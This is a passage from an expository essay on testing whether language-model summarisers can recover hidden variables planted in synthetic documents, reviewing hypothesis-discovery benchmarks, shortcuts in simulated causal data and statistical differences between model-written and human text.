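| Guessing from the task description | 63% | 24% | 19% |
| Reading some examples and proposing rules once | 81% | 36% | 30% |
| Revising the rules using examples they got wrong | 76% | 24% | 19% |
| HypoGeniC, which keeps up to 20 scored rules and adds new ones when they fail | 96% | 45% | 44% |

The models could list most of the features without seeing any data, so their descriptions of each feature are better evidence of discovery than the mere mention of it.

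The third row suggests a risk in repeated summarising. Revision left the models no better than guessing, even though they saw real examples in every round. For three of the four models, it barely changed how well the rules predicted new cases, so a model can move further from the planted rule without losing much accuracy. This doesn't prove that the rules drifted back to the models' expectations, because different mistakes can give the same average. The result is consistent with the idea that adding to a list of rules preserves more than rewriting it, but HypoGeniC also benefits from keeping 20 rules when wrong rules don't lower its score.

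### Hard rules and easy guesses

Even without any conflict, models often fail to find a planted rule. In the simplest datasets, where one feature determines the outcome, the best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had a discovery rate of 93.8 per cent using HypoGeniC. Its rate fell to 40.0 per cent when the researchers flipped many outcomes at random, 38.3 per cent when they added many irrelevant features, and 38.8 per cent when the decision tree had a depth of 4. All four models also did worse when the features appeared in ordinary prose instead of a plain list.

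The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 revision of *HypoBench* adds results for OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from 2025, which received all the training data at once and wrote 20 rules. Its discovery rate averaged 52 per cent over 11 datasets. On college admission, it scored 100 per cent at depth 2, 45 per cent at depth 3 and 25 per cent at depth 4. It found every feature each time, but its score fell because it failed to state how the features combined. There seems to be no published rerun on models from 2026.

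Guessing also explains part of the success on the easier tasks. Before seeing any data, all the models scored above 50 per cent on the simplest admission and shoe sales datasets, but below 20 per cent on voting and on a similar task about personality. With data, the best scores were 100 per cent on admission and shoe sales, 66.7 per cent on voting and 48.3 per cent on personality. The data added less than 50 points on admission and more than 46 on voting, so most of the difference between those two tasks was there before the models saw any examples. The final scores alone therefore overstate how much better the models are at discovering admission rules than voting rules, although the comparison of gains isn't exact because no model can score above 100.

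*HOLOGRAPH* (2025) shows the same effect more starkly in causal graphs. Given no data, a language model recovered a graph about lung disease with an F1 score of 0.67 when the variables had names such as "Smoking", but scored below 0.1 when they had names such as X0 and X1. Hiding the names is a good control for tables of data, but an experimenter can't hide the words in the council's letters, because those words are the evidence.

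### Admitting students with an F

For the admission task, Liu and colleagues reversed the rules in a second version of every dataset. For example, "Students with an A in maths are admitted" became "Students with an F in maths are admitted". A model that guesses the usual rule gets full marks on the first version. On the second, it gets credit for mentioning maths but none for the relation, so its discovery rate is zero.

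When the rules were simple, with at most five features or a depth of at most two, every model except GPT-4o mini still mostly found them. This is good evidence that the models were using the examples. As the rules became more complex, the average score fell below 15 per cent, and Qwen scored zero when there were many irrelevant features.

Most of this failure may be due to complexity rather than the models' expectations. The best model scored only 38.8 per cent at depth 4 even without the reversal, and o3 scored 25 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is an average over four models, so comparing it with the best score exaggerates the effect of the reversal. A fair comparison would use the same model's scores on both versions at the same difficulty.

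Still, the pattern is consistent with models falling back on their expectations when the evidence is hard to use. In the earlier example of two schemes, a strong prior decided the result when the summariser read one document but mattered little after it read five that agreed. With a reversed rule that uses one feature, all the examples support the same conclusion, whereas a rule with four levels divides them among many small groups.

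The result also depends on the judge, GPT-4o. To check the judge, two people rated 100 pairs of planted and proposed rules without seeing GPT-4o's scores. The table reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Two people | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules concern the same feature? | 92.0% agreement, kappa 0.80 | 89.1% agreement, kappa 0.71 |
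| How correct is the relation, on a five-point scale? | 97.1% within one point, kappa 0.86 | 78.1% within one point, kappa 0.64 |

Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4o's agreement with people as substantial, but the agreement is weakest on the relations, which are what the reversed rules test. If the judge scored every contradictory rule one point too high, at 0.25 instead of 0, a model that named all the features but got every relation backwards would score 25 per cent, which is more than the reported average. People should therefore check the judge's scores on a separate sample from the reversed datasets, where GPT-4o might itself be biased towards the usual rule.

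### A more obvious difference

In the council's letters, the lost bus route competes with four topics that are much easier to see. An older test, SynD5, from *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), creates a similar competition. Language models wrote its 54,000 texts, which vary in topic, genre and language. Each of its 300 problems has two sets of ten texts that differ in two ways. For example, one set might be entirely in English and the other in French, with 60 to 100 per cent of the first set about sport and the same share of the second about art.

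The program had to name the kind of difference specified in its goal, here topic. Language was a deliberately strong distractor. One part of the program proposed differences. An optional second part, the validator, checked each proposal against the texts and picked the one that best separated the two sets. The table shows how often the final answer matched the planted one.

| Model that proposes differences | With the goal | Without the goal |
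|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), with validator | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-4, with validator | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-4, without validator | 8% | 5% |

These models are long out of date, and the scoring was strict. Some planted topics were as specific as a sports team recruiting athletes, so "sport" counted only as similar. When similar answers were accepted, GPT-4 with the validator scored 53 per cent with the goal and 43 per cent without it. On a version built from *New York Times* articles, which varied in topic and location, GPT-4 scored 55 per cent with the goal and 28 per cent without it, so the goal also helped with text that wasn't written by a model.

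If someone asks only how two sets of texts differ, "one is in English" is a good answer, but SynD5 marks it wrong, so its scores without a goal need careful interpretation. *Searching for What Matters* describes a fairer rule for open questions, in which a true proposal that matches nothing planted counts as correct but doesn't count towards the share of planted mechanisms found. A summary of the council's letters that lists only the topics should be scored the same way, because a neutral prompt doesn't mention the bus.

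### Newer models and altered laws

Recent tests suggest that the strongest models can accept evidence against a familiar rule but still have trouble stating the unfamiliar one. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) altered 20 classical scientific laws, for instance by changing an exponent or adding an interaction between two inputs. In one task, the model had to choose between the original and altered versions, and in the other it had to write the formula from scratch. The table shows how often four of the nine models got the exact formula after seeing four measurements.

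| Model | Choosing, original law | Choosing, altered law | Writing, original law | Writing, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 36.7% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0% |

The researchers suggest that familiar expectations may keep models from accepting the altered laws. That is consistent with the results for Luna and Qwen, which chose the correct law much less often when it was the altered one, but not with the results for Sol and Astra, which chose the altered law about as readily as the original.

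A simpler explanation for the zeros is that a model may fail to state a surprising rule because it never considers the rule, rather than because it rejects the evidence. Four measurements can confirm a formula the model already knows, but many unfamiliar formulas fit the same four points. The altered laws are also often more complicated. In a separate set of tasks based on laws from 2026 papers, Astra was given eight measurements and predicted the altered law's results within the allowed error 65.3 per cent of the time, though it did not necessarily find the exact formula.

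The council could use the same pair of tasks. If a summariser omits the bus but picks it from a list of possible causes, and picks something else for the null corpus, then it can use the evidence, and its only failure was not thinking of the explanation.

Another way to deal with wrong expectations is to test them. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) altered a set of 800 wildlife observations so that five well-known patterns no longer held. For example, it moved 70 per cent of the fungus sightings to spring, although fungi usually peak in autumn. The paper's system proposes patterns, writes code to test them, and accepts only those that also hold in data it has set aside.

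The language model in this system proposed patterns from its own knowledge throughout the run. The tests rejected most of them, and the ones they accepted matched the altered data. A closed chain of summaries has no such test, so a plausible claim about fungi in autumn could survive every round. However, testing can't find a pattern that the model never proposes.

### Evidence in the prompt

A larger body of work examines what happens when a text contradicts something a language model learned in training. The results are mixed, with models following the text in some cases and what they learned in training in others.

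In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025), models had to combine a new premise with facts they already knew, but they often used only those facts. Extra training on such questions could damage their existing knowledge. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports similar failures on 40 real policy questions when the published evidence went against intuition.

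The model may have found the contrary evidence and still not used it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) describes a test of expressions that can be literal or figurative, in which evidence elsewhere in the text shows that the less expected meaning is right. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve this evidence 98.9 per cent of the time but chose the correct meaning in only 80.6 per cent of 175 conflicts. Other models did better, and the best reached 100 per cent. A summariser could similarly quote the complaints about distant playgrounds and early school starts without concluding that they have a common cause.

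*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) compares 14 models with an ideal Bayesian learner. After three examples that broke an expected rule, the models changed their predictions by only 9 to 43 per cent as much as the ideal learner would. Even a Bayesian learner that gave the better rule a prior of 0.005 would have made over 80 per cent of the change. The models also changed their predictions for cases unrelated to the exceptions. They reacted to the exceptions without adopting the rule that explained them, and no choice of prior would reproduce this. This is a problem for the theory of iterated learning, which assumes that each learner reasons correctly from its prior.

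Other models rely too heavily on the text. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested two models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. When given a passage with a wrong answer, the Qwen model was right only 8.2 per cent of the time and the Llama model 12.0 per cent, even though they were allowed to use their own knowledge. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to new experimental results rather than to their prior expectations. Some larger models sometimes point out the conflict. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B gave both the source's answer and its own, and objected to the source, in about a quarter of cases.

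Even reversed labels, the closest parallel to admitting students with an F, give mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models shown film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped followed the swap about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned to use swapped labels, including some with only about 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

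Part of the explanation may be how clearly the text supports one conclusion. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a finding that models accept coherent evidence against their knowledge but resist mixed evidence. The council's letters are deliberately mixed, with one paragraph in five pointing the wrong way, but a summary states its claims plainly and rarely contradicts itself.

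If the same is true of summarising, the first round matters most. The summariser would read 400 inconsistent letters and fall back on its default categories. In later rounds, it would find those categories stated plainly in the text and repeat them. The defaults would then persist in a closed chain partly because the summariser resists mixed evidence and partly because it trusts clear statements too much. Starting some chains from a false summary, as with the claim about new babies, would test for this excessive trust.

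### Summarising without labels or a goal

All the tests with planted rules give the model help that a summariser doesn't get. *HypoBench* attaches an outcome to every example. SynD5 sorts the texts into two sets and usually specifies what kind of difference to look for.

We can estimate how much the labels help by scoring each paragraph of a council letter as +1 if its complaint comes from the list typical of people who lost the bus and −1 otherwise, and scoring the writer's bus status in the same way. With the usual 80 per cent chance of a match, the correlation between bus status and one paragraph is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without labels, the summariser can only use the correlation between paragraphs in the same letter, which is 0.6² = 0.36.

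The number of letters needed to detect a correlation is roughly inversely proportional to its square, so the unlabelled pattern takes about (0.6/0.36)² = 2.8 times as many letters as the labelled one. If the chance of a match is 70 per cent, it takes about six times as many. Both estimates are for a reader who already knows which complaints belong to which list. A summariser would have to work that out too, so success with labelled examples is weak evidence of whether it would find the bus in unlabelled letters.

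Reversing a rule is also harder without labels, because swapping the two lists of complaints wouldn't change the letters. The experimenter has to change which complaints occur together. For example, half the writers could have a new dog, which would explain their complaints about litter on the paths, fireworks at night and the distance to the nearest park. A summariser that expects transport problems would probably connect the distant park with the early school start, although the two would be unrelated in this corpus.

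To show that the conflict itself causes a failure, the two corpora should differ in nothing else. *MemoReason* (2026) does this with questions about real and invented facts, filling the same document templates with each to keep the structure and reasoning the same. The council's two corpora could contain the same complaints equally often, with equally strong links between them, and differ only in which complaints go together. People who see the sorted letters should also be able to name the dog about as easily as the bus.

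## How realistic must the documents be for the result to apply to real text?

A summariser that finds the lost bus route in synthetic letters might still miss one in real letters. For the result to apply to real letters, the synthetic ones have to resemble them in the ways that affect a summary, and the planted variable, here the lost bus route, has to resemble the hidden variables in real letters. A corpus can meet either requirement without the other. For example, a language model could write 400 convincing letters whose hidden variable is a coin toss that corresponds to nothing in a real city. A file of shuffled words could also have a realistic hidden structure but be unreadable.

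The letters don't have to be realistic in every respect, since a wrong postcode does no harm if it doesn't affect the summary. But it is hard to know in advance which features matter, as researchers in causal discovery found.

### A shortcut in simulated data

Causal discovery programs estimate from a table of measurements which variables affect which. Researchers rarely know the right answer for real data, so they usually test the programs on simulations. A typical simulation creates a random network of causes, gives each link a random weight, and calculates each variable by adding up its weighted causes and random noise.

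Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that these simulations gave away much of the answer. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of causes without loops.) If A is the only cause of B and the link has weight w, then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies. B therefore varies more than A whenever w is above 1 or below −1. Researchers commonly drew the size of each weight evenly from between 0.5 and 2, so this happened two thirds of the time, and the noise made it more common still. Variance builds up along a chain of causes, so one could guess their order by sorting the variables from the least variable to the most.

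Reisach and colleagues call this pattern varsortability and measure it as the share of causal paths that lead from a less variable quantity to a more variable one. At a share of 0.5, variance gives no information about causal order, and the simulated data averaged above 0.94. A crude program that sorted the variables by variance and then used regression to choose the links did about as well as the much more sophisticated methods NOTEARS and GOLEM. Rescaling every variable to the same variance doesn't change what causes what, but it made NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM perform much worse. In real measurements of proteins in cells, varsortability was 0.57, so sorting by variance would be of little use there.

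Nobody seems to have intended this. It resulted from drawing each weight independently from a convenient range, which probably looked neutral. The council's letters involve similar choices, such as four topics of equal size and a fair coin toss for each writer.

Removing one shortcut can leave another. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a related pattern that survives rescaling, in which the share of a variable's variation that other variables explain also tends to rise along the causal order. In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) found the original shortcut in their own new benchmark, where varsortability averaged 0.93. The table shows F1 scores on their simplest data.

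| Program | Original data | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS, the best program | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| The same program with a random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Rescaling cut DYNOTEARS's lead over a random order from 0.20 to 0.03. Ferdous and Gani expect that other artefacts remain.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute the explanation. They built a three-variable example where sorting by variance gives the right order, yet NOTEARS and GOLEM returned a completely wrong network in all 100 simulations. They argue that the programs do badly after rescaling because they assume all variables are equally noisy. In simulated networks of 50 variables, rescaling made the largest noise variance about 2,000 times the smallest.

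This doesn't justify the benchmarks, since there is no general reason to expect equal noise in real data either. But it does make a lower score after a change to the data ambiguous, because the program may have lost either a shortcut or a condition it legitimately needs.

In letters, features such as length can provide a shortcut, as variance does in simulated data. Suppose the letters from people who lost the bus average 95 words and the others average 85, with a standard deviation of 10 words in each group. Someone who looked only at length would sort 69 per cent of the letters correctly, compared with 90 per cent for a careful reader of all three paragraphs. Reisach and colleagues recommend always reporting the crude program's score alongside the others. The council's experimenter could do the same with one program that sorts letters by length and another that uses only how often each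 word appears. If the summariser hardly beats them, its success is weak evidence about how it would perform on real letters. If it stops mentioning the bus once the experimenter cuts every letter to the same length, the cuts may have removed some of the real hints as well as the shortcut.

### How model prose differs from human prose

Zipf's law is the best-known statistical test of whether text is realistic, but it is also one of the easiest to pass. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (2024) compared the law's exponents in model-written and human text and found a difference of less than 0.03. However, *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that typing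 letters and spaces at random produces a similar curve. A single exponent could also hide differences among rare words, so it makes sense to fit common and rare words separately, as *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) does.

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the frequency curves for single words look very similar in human and model text, but the curves for sequences of several words diverge, and the model text is more repetitive.

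In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) measured this regularity with gzip, a common file-compression program that replaces repeated strings of characters, so more repetitive text ends up smaller. They compared human and model continuations of the same passages, all between 466 and 489 words long. The model text used words about as evenly as the human text but compressed further. It also became more compressible as it went on, especially after about 20 sentences, while the human text levelled off. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and their variants, so newer ones may differ.

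The gap narrowed in social media posts, where Hadad and colleagues compared Reddit with Moltbook, a site where the users are AI agents. A council letter of 90 words is also short, so repetition within each letter may not matter much. But the summariser reads 400 letters from one generator, and Hadad and colleagues compressed each document separately, so their results don't measure repetition between documents. The experimenter could compress all 400 letters as one file, then compress real letters of the same total length as another. If the synthetic file is much smaller after compression, the generator is probably expressing the same hints in the same words, and a summariser will find them more easily than in real letters.

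Human writers also use words in bursts. To measure this, researchers divide a text into segments and count each word in every segment. The standard deviation of a word's count tends to grow as a power of its average, a pattern known as Taylor's law. If words appeared independently, the exponent would be 0.5. *Taylor's law for Human Linguistic Sequences* (2018) found exponents of around 0.58 in over 1,100 texts in 14 languages. If the constant in the law is 1, this raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 14 for a word that averages 100 uses per segment.

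A small neural network from that time produced text with an exponent of 0.5, so it did not reproduce the bursts. *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* reports that text from newer models closely matches text written by people. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that found significant deviations across five properties of this kind. The evidence is therefore mixed and depends on the model.

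Even a generator with the right exponent could fail to reproduce the bursts that matter to the council. Each synthetic letter has three complaints, one per paragraph, whereas a real resident might write two pages about one broken bench. A summariser that weights topics partly by repetition could give the bench more weight than a hint that appears once in each of many letters.

### Structure over long distances

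Dependence in real text can extend far beyond a sentence or paragraph. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found weak correlations between characters thousands of characters apart, and these were even weaker in Wikipedia than in a large collection of web pages. Researchers often summarise long-range dependence with the Hurst exponent, which is about 0.5 when there is none. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) gives a median of 0.70 for language and about 0.5 for a collection of mathematics exercises.

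A 90-word letter has only about 500 characters, so a generator's failures at longer distances would hardly affect the council's corpus. They would matter more if the experimenter planted a variable in 50-page reports.

Prompting can make even short letters unrealistic. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) raises the possibility that models fail to reproduce the structure of human text because they infer a hidden context from the prompt, although a prompt may be more like an outside intervention that should leave the context unchanged. For example, if the prompt specifies a tired woman in her sixties, the model may infer that she lives alone and has a bad knee. These details come from the model's associations with such a person and could create correlations that real letters don't have.

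Checks on short sequences of words can't settle whether the larger structure is right. A program that had learned only which word tends to follow each pair of words could match the council's letters on every three-word sequence. But it wouldn't connect a distant playground in the first paragraph with a rose garden across town in the second, except by chance, so its letters would no longer reflect the lost bus. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calls a body of text shallow if its longer sequences are just what one would expect from its shorter ones. He proves that simple generators which learn from one another's unfiltered text can settle only in such a state, though he doesn't claim that language models work exactly this way.

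### Hidden variables that overlap

Losing a real bus route would affect people who live along certain streets, rather than people chosen at random. Those people might also be older or poorer than average, own fewer cars and send their children to the same school. The variable would be nested within a larger one, the neighbourhood, and both would influence which topics people write about.

The crossed design deliberately removes these connections, which makes the results easier to interpret but the documents less realistic. The experimenter could run the crossed design first and then a second version in which losing the bus depends on neighbourhood. The second version needs its own null corpus, with the same neighbourhoods and topics but no link between complaints and the bus. Otherwise, a summary that only identifies a poor neighbourhood could be credited with finding the lost bus.

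Real letters also contain many hidden variables at once, and few of them affect half the writers. The next table shows how the planted signal changes when fewer people lose the bus but everything else stays the same. The correlation is between two paragraphs of the same letter, each scored by which list of complaints it came from.

| Writers who lost the bus | Correlation between paragraphs | Letters needed, compared with the original design |
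|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.36 | The same |
| 20% | 0.26 | 1.8 times as many |
| 10% | 0.17 | 4.6 times as many |
| 5% | 0.10 | 14 times as many |

A summariser that detects the loss of a bus service when it affects half the writers could easily miss it when it affects 5 per cent. There would also be less reason to include the loss in the summary, because a dozen other circumstances might affect more people. An experimenter could plant ten variables, affecting between 2 and 50 per cent of writers, and see how common a variable must be for the summary to include it. This would be a much better guide to real letters than planting one variable that affects many writers.

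### Does real text contain variables like the bus?

According to the theory of natural latents, a good summary should keep a variable that explains what the parts of a text have in common and that a reader can recover from each part alone. No one seems to have published a measurement of how closely the hidden variables in ordinary text meet both conditions.

Topics probably meet the second condition better than the first. One of the BBC articles that Granese and colleagues used reports on a football match in which the goalkeeper David James helps Manchester City draw with Chelsea. Nearly any paragraph would reveal that the subject is sport. But knowing this doesn't explain why paragraph after paragraph mentions James, so the topic leaves a lot of the connection between paragraphs unexplained. The planted bus explains the connection well, but one paragraph is only a weak clue to it.

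There is also a more general reason to doubt that a short summary could explain all the connections within a long document. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) discusses Hilberg's hypothesis, which says that the information shared by neighbouring stretches of text keeps growing as a power of their length. For any hidden variable Λ,

I(past; future) ≤ H(Λ) + I(past; future | Λ)

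The left side is the information that the first half of a document gives about the second. The right side has two terms, the size of Λ in bits and the information that the halves still share once Λ is known. If the left side grows without limit and Λ stays the same size, the last term must grow too. Suppose two halves of 100 words share 20 bits, and the amount grows with the square root of the length. Two halves of 10,000 words would then share 200 bits. The topic and the bus together provide at most 3 bits, which would leave at least 197 unexplained.

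Much of what remains may be detail that no reader wants in a summary, such as names and turns of phrase. So if Hilberg's hypothesis is true, no short explanation can be complete, but short explanations of the things people care about may still be possible.

A pile of letters is more promising than a long document because different people wrote the parts. Two strangers' letters probably have little in common beyond the language and what was happening in the city at the time. But if a campaign group gave 60 residents the same template, their letters would share whole sentences that no fact about the city could explain.

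Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about dividing a system into parts applies here too, since nobody has shown that letters or paragraphs are the right way to divide text.

An experimenter with real letters could at least estimate the connections between their parts. Hadad and colleagues compress the first half of a document, then the whole document, and take the difference as the number of bytes the second half adds. If the second half compresses to 1,000 bytes alone but adds only 850 to the first, the first half saves 150 bytes. Gzip only finds repeated strings of characters, so it would detect a repeated "James" but not two differently worded complaints with the same cause. A language model's predictions would be a better measure. If the first half no longer improves predictions of the second once the model is also given a label, such as the neighbourhood, the label explains most of what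 the halves share.

### What success and failure would show

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether known hidden variables could be recovered from real measurements. They built a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The hidden variables were the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they knew the true values behind each photograph. They also made a simulated version, in which a program drew an image for each combination of settings.

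One method recovered the settings well from the simulated images, with an average correlation of 0.891, but the average was only 0.285 on the photographs. The two sets of images looked very similar and differed mainly in noise from the light and the camera, which the simulation had left out. The photographs did contain the information needed to recover the settings, since a simple program trained on the correct settings could read them from the photographs.

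Gamella and colleagues conclude that "only a negative result is truly informative". A method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complicated ones, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. Most of the methods they tested failed even on the simulated images.

The same reasoning applies to the letters, although it depends on how natural they are. Suppose a summariser that can find hidden variables in real letters has a 90 per cent chance of finding the planted bus, and one that can't still has a 50 per cent chance because the synthetic letters are easier. If both kinds were equally likely before the test, a success raises the probability that the summariser works on real letters to 64 per cent. A failure lowers it to 17 per cent, which is a much bigger change.

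Now suppose the letters are so odd that even a summariser that does well on real letters finds the bus only 60 per cent of the time. The probability that the summariser does well on real letters is then 55 per cent after a success and 44 per cent after a failure, so we learn little from either result.

Success on synthetic letters also can't establish how likely a particular summary of real letters is to be right. Suppose a summariser names the planted cause in 60 per cent of planted corpora and invents a cause in 5 per cent of null corpora, then reports a hidden cause in a pile of real letters. If half of all such piles contain a cause it could find, the report has a 92 per cent chance of being right, but if only one pile in 20 does, the chance is 39 per cent. Tests on synthetic corpora can measure the summariser's two rates, but not how common such causes are in real piles.

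Comparisons between summarisers may carry over to real text better than their exact scores. Shi and colleagues tested this for topic-modelling programs with two real collections that people had already labelled. They varied the number of common words such as "the" in one collection and the length of the documents in the other, which had 40,526 scientific abstracts. Synthetic corpora with similar properties reproduced the main patterns in both collections and the ranking of the four programs on the abstracts. This is encouraging, but the researchers say their synthetic corpora are far less complex than real ones, and the planted variables were topics, which both kinds of corpus express through word choice.

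*CausalProfiler* (2025) calls synthetic tests "indispensable" but insufficient, which seems right for summaries too. A result from synthetic letters with planted variables applies to real letters only if there is other evidence that the two are similar.

### The circularity objection

If a language model writes the letters, a summariser with similar training may find the planted variable only because the two models make the same associations.

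In the council's corpus, the complaints come from the experimenter's lists, which may also be wrong. Real people who lost their bus route might hardly mention playgrounds and instead write about missed hospital appointments or a daughter who had to give up a Saturday job. The experimenter could ask people in another city who have lost a bus route what they would complain about, and build the lists from their answers.

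The objection is also stronger against some claims than others. Suppose the claim is that a summariser can work out from residents' letters what the residents have in common. Language models learned from a great deal of human writing, so they share many associations with real residents too, and a good summary may depend on those associations. To answer the objection, it is then enough to show that the synthetic letters reflect the associations real residents have. But if the claim is that different minds would independently arrive at the concept of a lost bus route, the objection is close to decisive, and using real letters would not weaken it.

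Planting a meaningless variable would avoid shared associations. If the experimenter linked litter, early school starts and loud music for no reason, a summariser would have to find the link from the letters alone, without help from shared training. However, people's complaints usually go together for a reason, so a summariser might be right to ignore a link with no sensible explanation. It is therefore worth planting both kinds of variable, in separate corpora. A summariser that finds only the meaningful one, such as the lost bus, probably needs its knowledge of people to notice a pattern, and could miss real patterns that are unfamiliar.

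Riis describes public text as increasingly a mixture of human and model writing, and Hadad and colleagues used only Reddit posts from before 2018 to avoid text written by AI. If many residents now ask chatbots to write their letters to the council, model prose is a realistic imitation of those letters. The hidden variables would still come from the residents' lives, so the choice of complaints would need to stay realistic even if the prose didn't sound human.

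### From sampled words to real letters

An experimenter can run the same test on a series of increasingly realistic corpora rather than look for one perfectly realistic corpus. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a guide to causal discovery, similarly recommends using controlled simulations to diagnose failures and at least one real or partly real case to show that a method is useful.

| Corpus | What is realistic | What remains artificial |
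|---|---|---|
| Words sampled from a topic model | At most, word frequencies and bursts | The text has no meaning |
| Prose written by a language model | Sentences and whole letters | The style, and the planted variable |
| Recombined real sentences | The wording of each sentence | The way the sentences fit together |
| Real documents with withheld metadata | The text and the hidden variable | Only the removal of the label |

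For the last corpus, the council could take old letters and use their addresses and an old bus map to work out which writers lived along a withdrawn route. The summariser would see only the text, with the addresses removed. The addresses are an imperfect answer key, because some people on the route never took the bus and some who lived elsewhere did.

Shi and colleagues warn that using such labels as the correct answer assumes that the text reflects them. Research on networks has found surprisingly little support for the equivalent assumption. The experimenter should therefore train a classifier to predict the address group from the letters. If it can't, a summariser's failure to find the groups isn't evidence against the summariser. The letters should also be unpublished, because a language model could have learned a well-known collection together with its labels.

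The corpora should be about equally difficult, or the scores will reflect signal strength rather than realism. It is best to start with the real letters, because nobody can adjust them. Suppose the classifier gets 75 per cent of the real letters right, and each synthetic paragraph has an 80 per cent chance of coming from the expected list. The experimenter can lower that chance to about 67 per cent, so that a reader who goes with the majority of three paragraphs will also be right about 75 per cent of the time. The share of writers affected should match too. Ferdous and Gani built their benchmark so that researchers could change one property at a time in this way.

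The pattern of scores across the series is more informative than any one of them:

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Steady from model prose to real documents | Recovery doesn't depend on one generator's habits, so the synthetic results are a fair guide to similar real text |
| High for model prose, low for recombined sentences and real documents | The summariser relied on the generator's style or on associations they share |
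| High until the real documents, then low | The summariser can handle human wording, but the real variable is less clear or competes with others |
| Low for sampled words, high for everything else | The summariser needs meaningful text, and the sampled words were an unfair test |
| Low for synthetic text, high for real documents | The synthetic corpora were unnatural, or the summariser guessed or remembered the answer |
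| Low throughout, although classifiers and people succeed | The summariser doesn't recover hidden variables of this kind |

A steady score is convincing only if the null corpora also give steady results. A summariser that mentions transport in every summary would also score consistently if the experimenter counted only mentions. The model-written prose should come from several generators. *CausalArena* (2026) warns that a method may exploit the properties of one data generator. When Ferdous and Gani ran their check on equations someone else had written, they found a difficult task with no shortcut, the reverse of what they found on their own benchmark.

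If the score drops sharply, the experimenter can borrow Gamella and colleagues' idea of a simulated twin. A language model would rewrite each real letter in its own words but keep every complaint, so the twin would have the same hidden variable in different prose. If the summariser finds the withdrawn route in the twin but not in the originals, the human wording caused the failure. If it fails on both, the cause is more likely the real variable, which may be weaker than the planted one or mixed up with age and income.

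The twin may also lack important information, because a model that rewrites a letter may drop a detail that seems minor but matters, such as the time a resident now has to leave the house. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) describes a similar problem with programs that imitate real data automatically, which may fail to capture the causal patterns that ordinary statistical methods miss. The classifier should therefore do as well on the twin as on the original letters before anyone compares the summaries.
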